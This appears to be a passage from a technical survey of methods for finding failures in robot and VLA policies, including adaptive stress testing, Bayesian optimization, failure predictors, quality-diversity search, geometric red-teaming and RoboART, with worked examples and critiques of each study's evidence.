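Few published studies from 2025 or 2026 apply AST, with its reward for likely disturbances, to robot arms, legged robots or mobile robots. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method, but for ships. One likely reason is that people who test manipulation policies mostly vary scene settings that stay fixed during a run, and Kim sets AST aside because it targets sequences over time. Another may be that AST needs a probability for each disturbance, and a workshop rarely has data comparable to national radar data.

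Related methods are more common. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trains an adversary against the controller of a simulated four-legged ANYmal robot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's, with no term for how likely the attack is. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes a search for terrains that make a walking robot fail in different ways. Both methods can expose weaknesses, but neither ranks failures by how often they would occur.

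*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) is an older study, but the most useful for a tester because it compares a learned search with random testing in detail. Huck and colleagues simulated a robot that carries parts across a factory floor, and trained a simulated worker to collide with it. The worker's actions were a walking speed of up to 1.5 metres per second and a turning rate. They did not count collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind, since these are not the robot's fault. In one collision they found, the worker reached the robot through a gap in its laser scanners' coverage.

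The experiments used three starting positions, three scanner settings and three random seeds, with up to 20,000 runs each time. The better of two learned searches found more collisions than a random walk in 24 of 27 comparisons, but did much less to increase their variety. The collisions fell into eight or nine types, and the learned search found more types than the random walk in four of the nine set-ups, the same number in four and fewer in one. Without the laser scanner, the random walk found all eight types. A search can therefore find more collisions without revealing more faults.

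The two learned searches differed only in the reward. One rewarded the worker at every step for being close to the moving robot, and a worker can collect this reward by staying near the robot without ever hitting it. The other rewarded only the most dangerous moment of the run. The step-by-step version beat random walking in only 19 of the 27 comparisons, and Huck and colleagues report that exploiting the reward can severely reduce a search's ability to find unsafe states.

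### RoboMD: learning which scene changes break a policy

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) applies reinforcement learning to manipulation. Unlike in AST, the agent changes the scene, for example the colour of the table or the lighting, rather than disturbing the arm during a rollout. In the simpler version, the agent applies changes from a fixed list one after another until the policy fails.

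The main version can also make predictions about changes that are not on the list. The tester runs the policy under known changes and labels each rollout as a success or a failure. A neural network turns the camera image and a short text description into a point in a 512-dimensional space. Training pulls rollouts with the same outcome together and pushes those with different outcomes apart. The agent moves through this space, and each point it picks is predicted to have the same outcome as the nearest labelled rollout.

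The agent gains reward for a failure and loses reward for a success. Both amounts shrink as the point gets further from the labelled rollouts, and the agent is penalized for picking the same point repeatedly. The reward has no term for how likely a change is in use, so a red table counts as much as a slightly dim lamp. The policy never runs while the agent trains, so the search needs no new rollouts, but its results are predictions from old ones, and the tester has to run the policy to confirm them.

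Sagar and colleagues tested the rankings on 500 pairs, each with one success and one failure, so guessing would score 50%. RoboMD ordered the pairs correctly 80.7% of the time on average over three simulated tasks. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms reached 75.0% and 52.2%. General vision-language models did poorly, with Gemini 1.5 Pro scoring 44.3% and GPT-4o scoring 54.3% after seeing five examples. (GPT-4o's reported average without examples is 33.3%, but its three task scores average 44.3%.) These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

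None of these baselines runs the policy on randomly chosen scene changes, so they don't show whether the search saves rollouts. The cube-lifting task has only 21 changes on its list, and a tester could estimate the failure rate of each one directly by running it 20 times, for a total of 420 rollouts. RoboMD is more useful when the list is too long for that, or when the tester wants predictions for untried changes. On 21 changes outside its training data, its accuracy was between 61% and 80% across four simulated tasks. On a real UR5e arm, it correctly placed an unfamiliar object, a piece of bread, in a ranking of four.

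Sagar and colleagues also retrained a cube-lifting policy on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest. This used 1.3 GB of data and raised the policy's success rate from 67.91% to 92.83%. Retraining on all known failures used 9 GB and raised it to 85.48%. Retraining on one to five failures chosen without RoboMD gave between 71% and 81%, but retraining on six gave 64.76%, worse than no retraining, so these figures are probably quite noisy.

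For a fixed list of changes, the values in RoboMD's map of failure likelihoods are the agent's probabilities of choosing each change, so they sum to one and are not failure rates. If a policy failed every time under all 21 changes and the agent had no preference among them, the map would show about 5% for each.

### What depends on the disturbance model

AST finds the most likely failure under the probabilities the tester supplies. In the vibrating-table example, suppose people also work at the table, so one step in ten brings a disturbance with four times the usual spread. The single jolt then becomes about twice as likely as the ten nudges, and the search would find a different fault in the same policy.

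Lasting disturbances cause larger errors in the estimated density. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, given the state of the simulator. Suppose the arm carries a part heavier than its controller expects, and the tester models the resulting error as a fresh random draw at each of ten steps. A steady error of two standard deviations then lowers the log density by 20, compared with no error. The correct model draws the error once for the whole run, which lowers the log density by only 2. The wrong model understates the density of this failure by a factor of about 66 million, so the search will choose a rarer failure instead.

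The execution errors that Lee, Baek and colleagues simulate persist in this way. The error from backlash, for example, depends on the joint's previous position. A tester can handle this by drawing only the amount of wear at random, once per run, and letting the simulator calculate the error from the joint's motion.

A model can also leave out something that prevents failures. In the aircraft study, some near-collisions happened because a pilot suddenly steered towards the other aircraft. Real pilots hear a traffic alert well before that point, but the simulation had none, so Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues judged these cases to be even rarer than their model predicted. Somebody who knows the workshop should likewise check whether the model omits anything that would make the reported disturbances less likely.

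### One failure many times over

Once the agent has found a failure, the standard reward doesn't encourage it to look for a different one, only for more likely versions of the same one. After 2,000 rollouts, the tester may have hundreds of failing runs in which the part drifts to the left and none in which a camera cable comes loose.

The aircraft study reduced this problem by starting a separate search from each of many encounters, though the 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed still came from just 10 of them. The workshop tester can likewise start separate searches from many scenes drawn from real use. After finding a failure, the tester can also redefine failure to exclude it and search again. RoboMD's penalty for repeated choices is a weaker remedy because it covers only consecutive repeats.

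### A likely path is not a failure rate

The search found near-collisions in 18% of two-aircraft encounters. In almost six million random simulations with the same kind of encounter model, a later ACAS X prototype had near-collisions in about 0.017% of encounters. The first figure is about a thousand times higher because it is the share of starting positions from which the search could reach a near-collision by choosing the pilots' behaviour.

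The density of the most likely path doesn't give the failure rate either. In the example of the ten nudges, if the fingers miss whenever the part has drifted at least 10 mm in one direction, the chance of a miss is about 1 in 1,300 for each ten-step stretch. If they miss only when every one of the ten nudges is at least 1 mm in that direction, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. The most likely failing path is the same in both cases, ten nudges of 1 mm, and has the same density. The rate also depends on how many neighbouring paths fail, which the search does not measure. To estimate the rate from runs that an algorithm steered towards failure, the tester has to reweight them by how likely they were in use, a technique called importance sampling.

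## Bayesian optimization and learned failure predictors

Adaptive stress testing takes thousands of rollouts. On a real arm, at Cowling's pace of 50 seconds each, 2,000 rollouts would take about 28 hours. A tester who can afford only a hundred has to choose each one carefully, and the usual tool for this is Bayesian optimization. It normally varies conditions that stay fixed during a rollout, such as where the part lies, and it doesn't need to know how likely they are. The tester

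1. runs the policy under a few conditions spread over the ranges and records a failure score for each
2. fits a surrogate model to the scores, which predicts the score of any untried condition and gives the uncertainty of that prediction
3. uses a selection rule that weighs the prediction against the uncertainty to choose the next condition, and runs the policy there
4. adds the new score to the data and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

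For the first step, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of two to five rollouts per factor and place the rollouts by Latin hypercube sampling (*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, 2025).

### Predicting scores with a Gaussian process

The most common surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown scores at all conditions as jointly normally distributed, with a strong correlation between similar conditions. A function called the kernel sets the covariance. For one factor, a standard choice is

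k(x, x′) = s² exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

Here s² is the variance of the score before any testing, and ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which the score can change a lot. With several factors, each has its own length scale and the terms add up inside the exponent. (*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* leaves out the 2, so the same curve has a length scale about 1.4 times as large there.)

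Suppose the tester has run n conditions and put their scores in a list y. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between the tested conditions, k(x) the list of kernel values between a new condition x and each tested one, and σₙ² the variance of the random noise in a score. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction at x has

mean μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

variance σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

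The mean is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The variance is small near tested conditions and rises towards s² far from them. Its formula doesn't contain the scores y, so for a given kernel it depends only on which conditions were tested. The software usually sets s², the length scales and the noise to the values that make the observed scores most probable.

### Choosing the next condition

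The lower-confidence-bound rule picks the condition with the lowest value of

μ(x) − 2σ(x)

This bound is roughly the worst score still plausible at x. A condition can have a low bound because the model predicts a bad score there or because nobody has tested anything near it. Replacing the 2 with a larger number makes the search explore more.

Let x be the position of the workshop part across the table, from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The Gaussian process has a prior mean of 0, a variance of 1, a length scale of 0.2 and no noise. The first rollout, at x = 0.5, scores 0.3. At x = 0.55 the kernel value is exp(−0.05²/0.08) = 0.97, so the posterior mean is 0.97 × 0.3 = 0.29 and the posterior variance is 1 − 0.97² ≈ 0.06.

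| Position of the part | Kernel value | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.80 | −1.41 |
| 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.98 |

Given a choice between 0.55 and 0.70, the search tries 0.70, because the first rollout leaves little uncertainty about 0.55. If it can search the whole table, it picks one of the edges, where the bound is lower still. Early picks at the extremes of the ranges are normal for this rule.

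Suppose the tester tests 0.70 and the arm fails with a score of −0.1. After refitting, the model's mean crosses zero at about 0.65, which is now its best estimate of where failures begin.

From here on, the lower-bound rule is drawn to the worst scores. The owner may care more about the edge of the failure region, for instance to decide how far to the right the arm may safely work. To trace the edge, the tester can instead pick the condition with the highest value of

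2σ(x) − |μ(x)|

which is large where the predicted score is close to zero and still uncertain. Where the mean is positive, this is just the lower bound with its sign reversed, so the two rules agree. They differ where the model already predicts failure. Take one position with a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another with −0.1 and 0.3. The lower-bound rule chooses the first (−1.0 against −0.7), and the edge rule chooses the second (0.5 against −0.6).

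Two other rules are common. Probability of improvement picks the condition most likely to score worse than the worst result so far. Thompson sampling draws one random curve from the fitted Gaussian process and tests the condition where that curve is worst.

### A search that missed one kind of failure

Awasthi and colleagues compared these last two rules on a hand-written planner that steers a simulated car past a slower vehicle on a two-lane road. They varied the speeds of both vehicles and the gap between them. A full grid of 1,331 simulations had shown two kinds of failure. The car left the road in 56 runs, and the planner could not compute any solution at the start in 52. They then ran ten searches for each combination of rule and score, with at most 150 simulations per search.

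Every search with Thompson sampling found both kinds of failure. Probability of improvement missed one kind in five of ten searches when the score was the car's sideways displacement, and in two of ten when the score was only whether the planner had found a solution. With the displacement score, probability of improvement tended to stay close to the first failure it found.

The displacement score also hid one kind of failure. When the planner found no solution, the car never drove, and the simulation recorded its starting position of 1.75 metres, well inside the 3.5-metre limit, so the surrogate treated these failures as safe. In a larger experiment with six factors, one search on displacement alone needed 472 simulations to find them. Alternating between the two scores found them sooner and more reliably, which is another reason to keep a separate score for each kind of failure.

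Awasthi and colleagues describe their method as up to two orders of magnitude more efficient than running the whole grid, but random choice is the fairer comparison. Each kind of failure took up about 4% of the three-factor grid, so random picks would find both after about 37 simulations on average. In the six-factor grid, where almost a third of the runs left the road, random picks would need about 28. The three-factor searches needed fewer than 100 on average, so the results don't show that the search was faster than picking at random.

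### Where robots break the method

Bayesian optimization struggles with many factors because a rollout is informative only within a few length scales. If eight factors each run from 0 to 1 with a length scale of 0.2, two random conditions are about 1.15 apart, or nearly six length scales, and the kernel value between them is about 6 in 100 million. Each rollout then gives almost no information about most of the space, so the uncertainty is nearly equal everywhere and the search is little better than random testing. *AutoODD* (2025), a paper on searching for failures in black-box models, describes the same problem as many directions looking "equally promising".

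Fitting a separate length scale for each factor helps, because a factor that hardly matters gets a long length scale and has almost no effect on the model's predictions. Corso and colleagues describe two other remedies. One searches over a handful of numbers and uses a random projection to map them to values for all the factors, which works if only a few combinations of factors matter. The other fits one model to the whole space to choose a promising region, fits a second model inside that region, and moves to another region when the scores there stop getting worse.

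The kernel above assumes that scores vary smoothly, but a shift of a few millimetres can turn a firm grasp into a miss. *Mobi-π* (2025), which looks for good places to park a mobile robot before a learned policy takes over, reports that small changes in camera viewpoint can also change the score abruptly when something blocks the view or moves out of reach.

Suppose the arm scores 0.4 at x = 0.5 and at x = 0.7. With the same kernel as before, the model predicts 0.44 at x = 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so even the lower bound is positive. If a post hides the part from the camera between 0.58 and 0.62, the model gives no reason to test there. A rougher kernel, such as the Matérn, keeps the uncertainty higher between tests. Decision trees, which split the space at thresholds, can represent jumps directly. Neither can reveal a failure region that no rollout has come near, so it is worth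 reserving some rollouts for evenly spread tests throughout.

**Yes-or-no results.** Kim records each rollout as a success or a failure and sorts the failures into missed grasps, lost grips, collisions and timeouts. These labels help in deciding what to fix, but before the first failure they don't show a Gaussian process which successes came close to failing. Where a force or distance margin isn't available, a person can grade progress. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* grades a task in which the arm lifts the lid off a pot and drops a block inside: 0.5 points for moving within 10 cm of the lid, 2 for lifting it, 4.5 for grasping the block and 6 for finishing. This scale is useful when searching for unfinished tasks, but not when searching for harm.

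**Random outcomes.** If the same scene can score differently each time, the noise term σₙ² keeps the model from treating a single result as exact. In the worked example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 leaves an uncertainty of 0.29 at x = 0.5 even after the rollout there, so it can make sense to run that position again. But the standard model assumes that the noise is bell-shaped and equally large everywhere. A grip that either holds or slips gives two separate clusters of scores. The predicted mean lies between them and, like any average of margins, can hide the slips.

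One remedy is to use a surrogate that can predict two clusters, such as a mixture density network, which is a neural network that outputs a blend of several bell curves. Another is to run important scenes several times and model the failure rate as well as the margin.

### Gaussian processes on learned policies

Many robot engineers know Bayesian optimization as a way to tune controllers, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews that use. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly applied it to learned policies to measure performance or find good settings, rather than to search for failures.

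The most detailed hardware study is *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. It tests π0, a VLA model, further trained for three tasks on a UR5e arm. The factors were the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, three table heights and three camera positions. The team first ran all 2,331 valid combinations, at about a minute each, and then simulated the search by choosing from the recorded results. Each simulated search started with 30 random rollouts and stopped at 100. Its selection rules favored the rollouts expected to improve the surrogate most, whether or not they were likely to fail.

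Within 100 rollouts, this approach typically reached random testing's best accuracy 20 to 40 rollouts sooner. The best surrogate overall was a group of neural networks rather than a Gaussian process. The saving is worthwhile on hardware, but the study measured how well the surrogate maps performance, not how quickly a search would find a rare failure. The study also treats the policy's randomness as negligible because its policy behaved consistently when repeated. Cowling's policies did not, so a tester should repeat rollouts on a few scenes before relying on single ones.

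*Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) extends the idea to several policies and tasks and accounts for the effort each trial takes. *Mobi-π* uses Bayesian optimization to find the robot base position from which a learned policy is most likely to succeed. Reversing the sign of the objective would make it search for the worst position. In driving research, *D4+* (2025) uses Bayesian optimization to find harmful manoeuvres in the CARLA simulator.

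### FATE-VLA: a failure predictor for VLA models

The clearest test of a guided search on VLA models is *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026), which uses simple pass/fail classifiers instead of a Gaussian process. It starts from adaptive random testing, an older software-testing method. At each step, this method generates a set of random candidate scenes and runs the one whose nearest already-tested scene is farthest away. This spreads the tests apart without using their results.

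Their sorting algorithm works this way until it has seen at least one success and one failure. It then trains a classifier on all the scenes so far and retrains it after every rollout. At each later step, the algorithm sorts the new candidates from most to least distant and runs the first one that the classifier predicts will fail. If the classifier predicts no failures, the algorithm runs the most distant candidate.

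The weighted algorithm begins in the same way but then draws some of its candidates from the neighbourhood of earlier failures. It uses a random forest, an average over many decision trees, to estimate each candidate's probability of failure, and runs the candidate with the highest value of

α × (predicted probability of failure) + (1 − α) × (distance, scaled from 0 to 1)

The weight α is the share of the budget spent, capped at 0.85. For example, one scene might have a failure probability of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2, and another 0.4 and 0.8. After 50 of 200 rollouts, α is 0.25 and the scenes' values are 0.375 and 0.70, so the search runs the second scene, which is more distant. After 170 rollouts, α is 0.85 and the values are 0.795 and 0.46, so it runs the first, which is more likely to fail.

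Kanwal and colleagues tested both algorithms in SimplerEnv, a simulator for robot policies, on the single task of picking up an object. They chose this task because VLA models had done best on it in earlier studies. Each scene contained one of seven objects (a drinks can, a plastic bottle, an eggplant, a carrot, an apple, a spoon or a sponge) at a position and orientation that the algorithm could vary. They ran each search ten times on each of four VLA models, with 200 rollouts per search. For each model, the table gives the median share of scenes that failed with the better of the two algorithms.

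| VLA model | Random choice | Adaptive random testing | Best guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% (sorting) |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% (sorting) |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% (weighted) |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% (weighted) |

For GR00T-N1.6, the guided search found about 131 failures in 200 rollouts (65.3%), compared with about 71 for random choice. On the first three models, it had found more failures than either baseline within about 50 rollouts. The 65.3% is not GR00T-N1.6's failure rate, because the search chose scenes where the policy looked likely to fail.

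Spreading the tests apart added about one percentage point. When failures take up a third of the space, about a third of the scenes will be failures whether the set is evenly spread or random. Spreading might help more in finding a small failure region, but this experiment had no small regions to test that on.

The sorting algorithm found nearly twice as many failures, but they covered only slightly more of the table and involved fewer objects. Kanwal and colleagues also measured how much of the table the object's path covered in the failed rollouts. For GR00T-N1.6, this rose from 78.2% under random choice to 83.0% with the sorting algorithm. But the share of objects with at least one failure fell from 95.7% to 84.8%, about six of the seven, because the search kept returning to the objects most likely to fail. The weighted algorithm avoided this, finding failures on 97.1% of objects with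 a failure share of 62.8%.

The search space was also small, with no changes in lighting, friction, weight or camera. Each scene ran once, so some failing scenes might have passed on another try.

### Policies that rarely fail

All four models failed in at least a third of randomly chosen scenes, but testers most need a search when failures are rare. If an arm fails only in a region making up 1% of the space, finding the first failure takes about 100 random rollouts on average. FATE-VLA's classifier can't start without a failure. Before that, the algorithm is just adaptive random testing, and afterwards it has a single failure to learn from.

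The best recent evidence on rare failures comes from agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such training leaves a log of thousands of episodes, including many failures. The testing tool INDAGO uses this log to train a classifier that predicts failure from an episode's starting conditions, then searches for new conditions that the classifier scores as likely to fail. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds the goal of finding tests that differ from one another.

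*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the step-by-step records. It trains a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe and do next, and whether the episode will end in failure. Given new starting conditions, the network generates several imagined episodes, and the score is the average predicted failure. A simulator only has to run after the search has chosen its tests.

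Xu and colleagues tried this on a car that parks itself, a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright, and a small car that drives from camera images. One of the methods they compared it with was a Gaussian process trained on the same logs. In the version below, each method scored 3,000 candidate conditions with ten copies of its predictor, and they ran the 50 that ranked highest. The random-choice column is the failure rate multiplied by 50.

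| Agent | Failure rate | Expected failures from 50 random tests | New failures, Gaussian process | New failures, DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 3.3 | 7.6 | 21.5 |
| Camera-driven car | 12.8% | 6.4 | 6.7 | 12.2 |

The Gaussian process found roughly twice as many failures as random testing on the first two agents and almost no more on the third. DreamTest found far more, and its advantage over random testing was largest where failures were rarest. Most of the parking tests it proposed still found no failures.

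A search that starts from failures in the log raised the parking figure to 14.5. But Xu and colleagues count a failure as new if any number in its starting conditions, rounded to four decimal places, differs from the number in a logged failure, so some "new" failures could be close copies of old ones. They also grouped the failures by how the episodes unfolded, and DreamTest's failures covered the most groups at almost every level of detail they tried.

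A training log includes results from earlier versions of the agent as well as the final one, so a failure predictor trained on it partly learns faults that later training removed. Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 of the logged parking conditions with the finished agent. It passed 71 that the log recorded as failures and failed 20 that the log recorded as passes, so its failure rate was 1.4%, compared with 2.6% in the log.

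Similar evidence appears to be missing for VLA models that rarely fail, and the method doesn't carry over easily. Developers usually train these models on demonstrations, which are mostly successes, so there is no log of failures to learn from. The workshop owner would have to run the thousands of rollouts first, and at a failure rate of 1.4%, 5,000 random rollouts would already contain about 70 failures before anyone trained a predictor. Learning from logs makes more sense when the rollouts already exist, for example because the developer refined the policy by reinforcement learning or kept records from deployed robots.

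## Generating scenes and object shapes that make a policy fail

A search that always tests where failure looks most likely tends to return many versions of the same fault, as FATE-VLA's sorting algorithm did. An engineer repairing the workshop policy would find a few different failures more useful than many copies of one. Quality diversity search is designed to find different failures by keeping the worst case it finds in each of many categories.

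### A grid that keeps the worst case in each cell

Suppose the tester chooses two properties of a scene, the brightness of the light and the number of obstacles near the part. Ten levels of brightness and six obstacle counts make a grid of 60 cells. The search then

1. runs the policy in a few scenes and files each scene in the cell it belongs to
2. picks a scene from a filled cell and changes it slightly
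3. runs the policy in the new scene and works out its cell
4. keeps the new scene if the cell is empty, or if the policy fails there more often than in the scene already stored
5. returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Each scene competes only with others in its cell. If the arm fails in 90% of rollouts under strong glare and in 50% when three obstacles crowd the part, the search keeps both scenes because they are in different cells. Keeping milder scenes can also help it find new failures, since a dim scene with a 30% failure rate may be two small changes away from a dim, crowded one with 80%.

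A plain search for the worst case has nothing to keep it from settling on one kind of failure. CMA-ES, a common optimizer for such problems, draws batches of scenes from a bell-shaped distribution over the scene parameters. After each batch, it moves and reshapes the distribution towards the scenes with the most failures. Once a batch lands in the glare region, the next batch comes mostly from there too, and the search gets no reward for leaving. It ends with a tight cluster of glare scenes.

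### Q-DEG: categories taken from the policy itself

The VLA search by Zhao and colleagues, called Q-DEG, applies this idea to the 25 scene parameters described earlier. Its categories come from the policy's activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output, rather than from the tester. At the start of each rollout, Q-DEG records the activations just before the layers that produce the robot's actions, a list of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on the model. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which these lists vary most over a sample of scenes, and Q-DEG divides the plane they span into 100 × 100 cells, which serve as the categories. Roughly speaking, two scenes fall into different cells if the policy processes them differently at the start of the rollout.

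Q-DEG draws its scenes with CMA-ES but changes the reward. Each cell has a threshold t that starts at zero. A scene with measured failure rate f earns f − t, and then the threshold rises a little:

t ← 0.9 t + 0.1 max(f, t)

The first scene with f = 0.75 in an untouched cell scores 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075. The fifth such scene in that cell scores only 0.49, less than a scene with f = 0.5 in another untouched cell, so the search gradually moves to other cells. If the threshold jumped to the highest rate seen in the cell, the second scene would score nothing, as would any scene there with a lower f, and CMA-ES would have very little to guide its search.

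Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with plain CMA-ES and with random changes close to the default scene. Each method had 3,200 rollouts on each of three VLA models, enough to test 800 scenes four times each. They counted the scenes in which the policy failed at least once and succeeded at least once. All three methods found hundreds of these scenes, whereas the evenly spread scenes described earlier included few or none on two of the three models. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG, except on π0.5, the hardest model to make fail, where Q-DEG found more. Q-DEG's scenes were also the most visually varied on all three models, measured by how much a general image-recognition network's representations of their first camera images differed.

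A new background colour counts as variety by that measure, so the comparison doesn't show that Q-DEG found more distinct faults. Q-DEG's scenes also weren't always harder. For each method, Zhao and colleagues measured the original models' success rate in a held-out fifth of the scenes.

| VLA model | Default scenes | Scenes from random changes | Scenes from CMA-ES | Scenes from Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
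| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |

Q-DEG found the hardest scenes for π0.5 and the easiest for π0-FAST. Random changes near the default scene were enough to expose many failures in a weak policy.

### Why Q-DEG's archive is not a map of the worst cases

Q-DEG's rule of scoring a scene as zero when all four rollouts fail, discussed earlier for single scenes, also steers the search as a whole. If the policy fails in a scene with probability p, its average measured rate is

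p − p⁴

This is highest at p = 0.63. A scene where the policy fails 95% of the time averages 0.14, about the same as a scene where it fails 14% of the time. So the search moves toward scenes where the policy is unreliable and away from those where it nearly always fails.

A tester who wants the worst cases should count four failures in four trials as a failure rate of 1, and check separately that the scene is solvable.

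The categories also lose information, because the two directions keep about half of the variance in the activations. Scenes that differ only in the other half share a cell, and the search gains little by finding a second fault there. The activations also come from the first moment of the rollout, when an oily part that looks dry would produce the same activations as a dry one. If the tester added friction to the search, those two scenes would compete for one cell. An empty cell usually means that the search never reached it, since 800 scenes can fill at most 8% of 10,000 cells.

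A tester can instead choose categories by hand, such as friction and mass. The results are easier to read, but they depend on the tester guessing which properties separate one fault from another.

### Bending objects until the policy fails

Q-DEG moves objects but never changes their shape, although a robot arm in a workshop will handle parts shaped differently from those in its training data. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for small shape changes that make a policy fail.

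A simulator usually represents an object as a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. The tester marks some corners of the triangles as handles, which the search may move, and others as anchors, which stay in place. Moving one handle on its own would pull out a spike. To avoid this, the method gives each triangle a 3 × 3 matrix that describes how it stretches and turns. It adjusts the matrices until the handles reach their target positions, and after each adjustment it solves for the surface that best fits all the matrices. This lets the neck of a bottle, for example, bend smoothly.

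The search starts with a set of random handle movements. In each round it

1. adds random noise to the movements of some of the handles, chosen at random
2. builds the bent objects and runs the policy on each of them in many parallel simulations, with varied starting positions
3. keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and copies them to make the next set.

Changing only some handles at a time lets the search refine one part of a shape without spoiling the rest. The search doesn't need access to the policy's internals. A person can choose the handles, or GPT-4o can propose them from pictures of the object and a description of the task.

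Goel and colleagues tested policies for three tasks: grasping 22 household objects, opening a drawer, and inserting a plug into a socket. None of the policies was a VLA model. The insertion policy had two versions, one that reads exact positions from the simulator and one that takes a 3D point cloud as input. The table gives the relative drop in success, so a policy that falls from 90% to 45% has a 50% drop. In the last column, the average handle movement had to stay below a limit.

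| Task | Handles from GPT-4o | Handles from a person | Movement limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 76% | 63% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 62% | 99% | 45% |
| Insertion, exact positions | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Insertion, 3D points | 78% | 72% | 43% |

Random handle movements, without any optimization, were enough to lower success on the grasping task by 63% to 65%. Optimization increased the drop to 68% with handles picked at random from a list of candidates, and to 76% with handles from GPT-4o. A tester could therefore try random bending on a grasping policy first, and run a search only if the policy still performs well.

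Shapes may rank worst in simulation partly by chance, so hardware checks matter. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed some of these shapes. On an xArm 6 robot, with 40 attempts per shape, the insertion policy's success rate fell from 90% with the original plug to 22.5% and 55% with two printed ones. In simulation, the rates for those two were 25% and 45%. On a Franka arm, with 20 attempts per printed shape, grasping success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. The large drops on hardware for all four shapes are good evidence that these faults are real. Four shapes are too few to estimate what share of simulated failures would also occur on hardware, and Goel and colleagues warn that results may transfer less well for other tasks and objects.

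The plug shapes were also possible to insert. After further training on them in simulation, the insertion policy succeeded with the two printed plugs in 90% and 82.5% of real attempts.

A shape that makes the policy fail may still fall outside the operating conditions. If all the workshop's parts come from one mould, a bulge of several millimetres will never occur, and the tester should set the movement limit from measured parts. The method also needs a mesh without holes, and a raw scan of a part often has them. Each deformation takes about 22 seconds on a fast graphics card, so trying 300 shapes one after another takes almost two hours for the deformations alone.

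### Predicting failures from edited photographs

Geometric Red-Teaming needs a simulator in which the policy works well. For a policy that relies on camera images from a real room, building one that looks right can take months. RoboART, the method of Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, needs no simulator and no rollouts in the changed conditions. It works as follows:

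1. Take 100 camera images from the start of ordinary episodes that the developer held back from training.
2. Have an image-editing model make the same change to each of them, such as adding a person near the table. A vision-language model picks the best of four attempts or rejects them all.
3. Feed each edited image to the policy and measure how far its internal representation lies from those of the most similar training images.
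4. Flag the image as an anomaly if that distance exceeds a threshold.
5. Predict a success rate equal to one minus the share of flagged images.

Both policies in the study succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials, so the method sets the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary images. If a change to the table raises the flagged share to 90%, the predicted success rate is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues trained two policies on more than 3,000 grasping demonstrations and ran over 500 hardware trials under twelve changed conditions: three lighting colours, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person close to the table, and a different table height. For one policy, the new table height cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference. This would have been hard to guess, but RoboART ranked the two changes correctly.

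The predicted success rate differed from the measured one by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The rank correlations were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 means the predictions ordered the conditions perfectly. A success rate measured over 20 trials differs from the true rate by at most 0.09 on average, so noise could explain most of the 0.10 error but only about half of the 0.19, although Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly within that noise.

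RoboART assumes that the policy fails when an image is unfamiliar to it and succeeds when the image is familiar. There are several ways for this to go wrong:

- **The change doesn't show in the image.** A heavier part or an oily one can look the same as before, so RoboART predicts no loss of performance. For the workshop arm, this rules out some of the most important conditions.
- **The policy copes with the unfamiliar scene.** A policy may represent a new tablecloth very differently and still grasp the part. RoboART then predicts a failure that doesn't happen.
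- **The trouble starts later.** The method uses only the first image of each episode, so it misses a hand that reaches in halfway through.
- **The edit is unrealistic.** An edit that changes the colour of the light leaves the shadows as they were. The method also edits the overhead and gripper cameras' images separately, so an added object may not have the same shape in both.

The calibration doesn't test the assumption either. It makes the share of flagged ordinary images match the ordinary failure rate, but the flagged images need not show the scenes in which the policy fails.

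Majumdar and colleagues also ran the detector on real first images from the hardware trials, to separate the detector's errors from the editing errors. The prediction errors were 0.20 and 0.21. These figures are noisier because they come from about 20 images per condition instead of 100, but they give no reason to think that better editing alone would fix the method.

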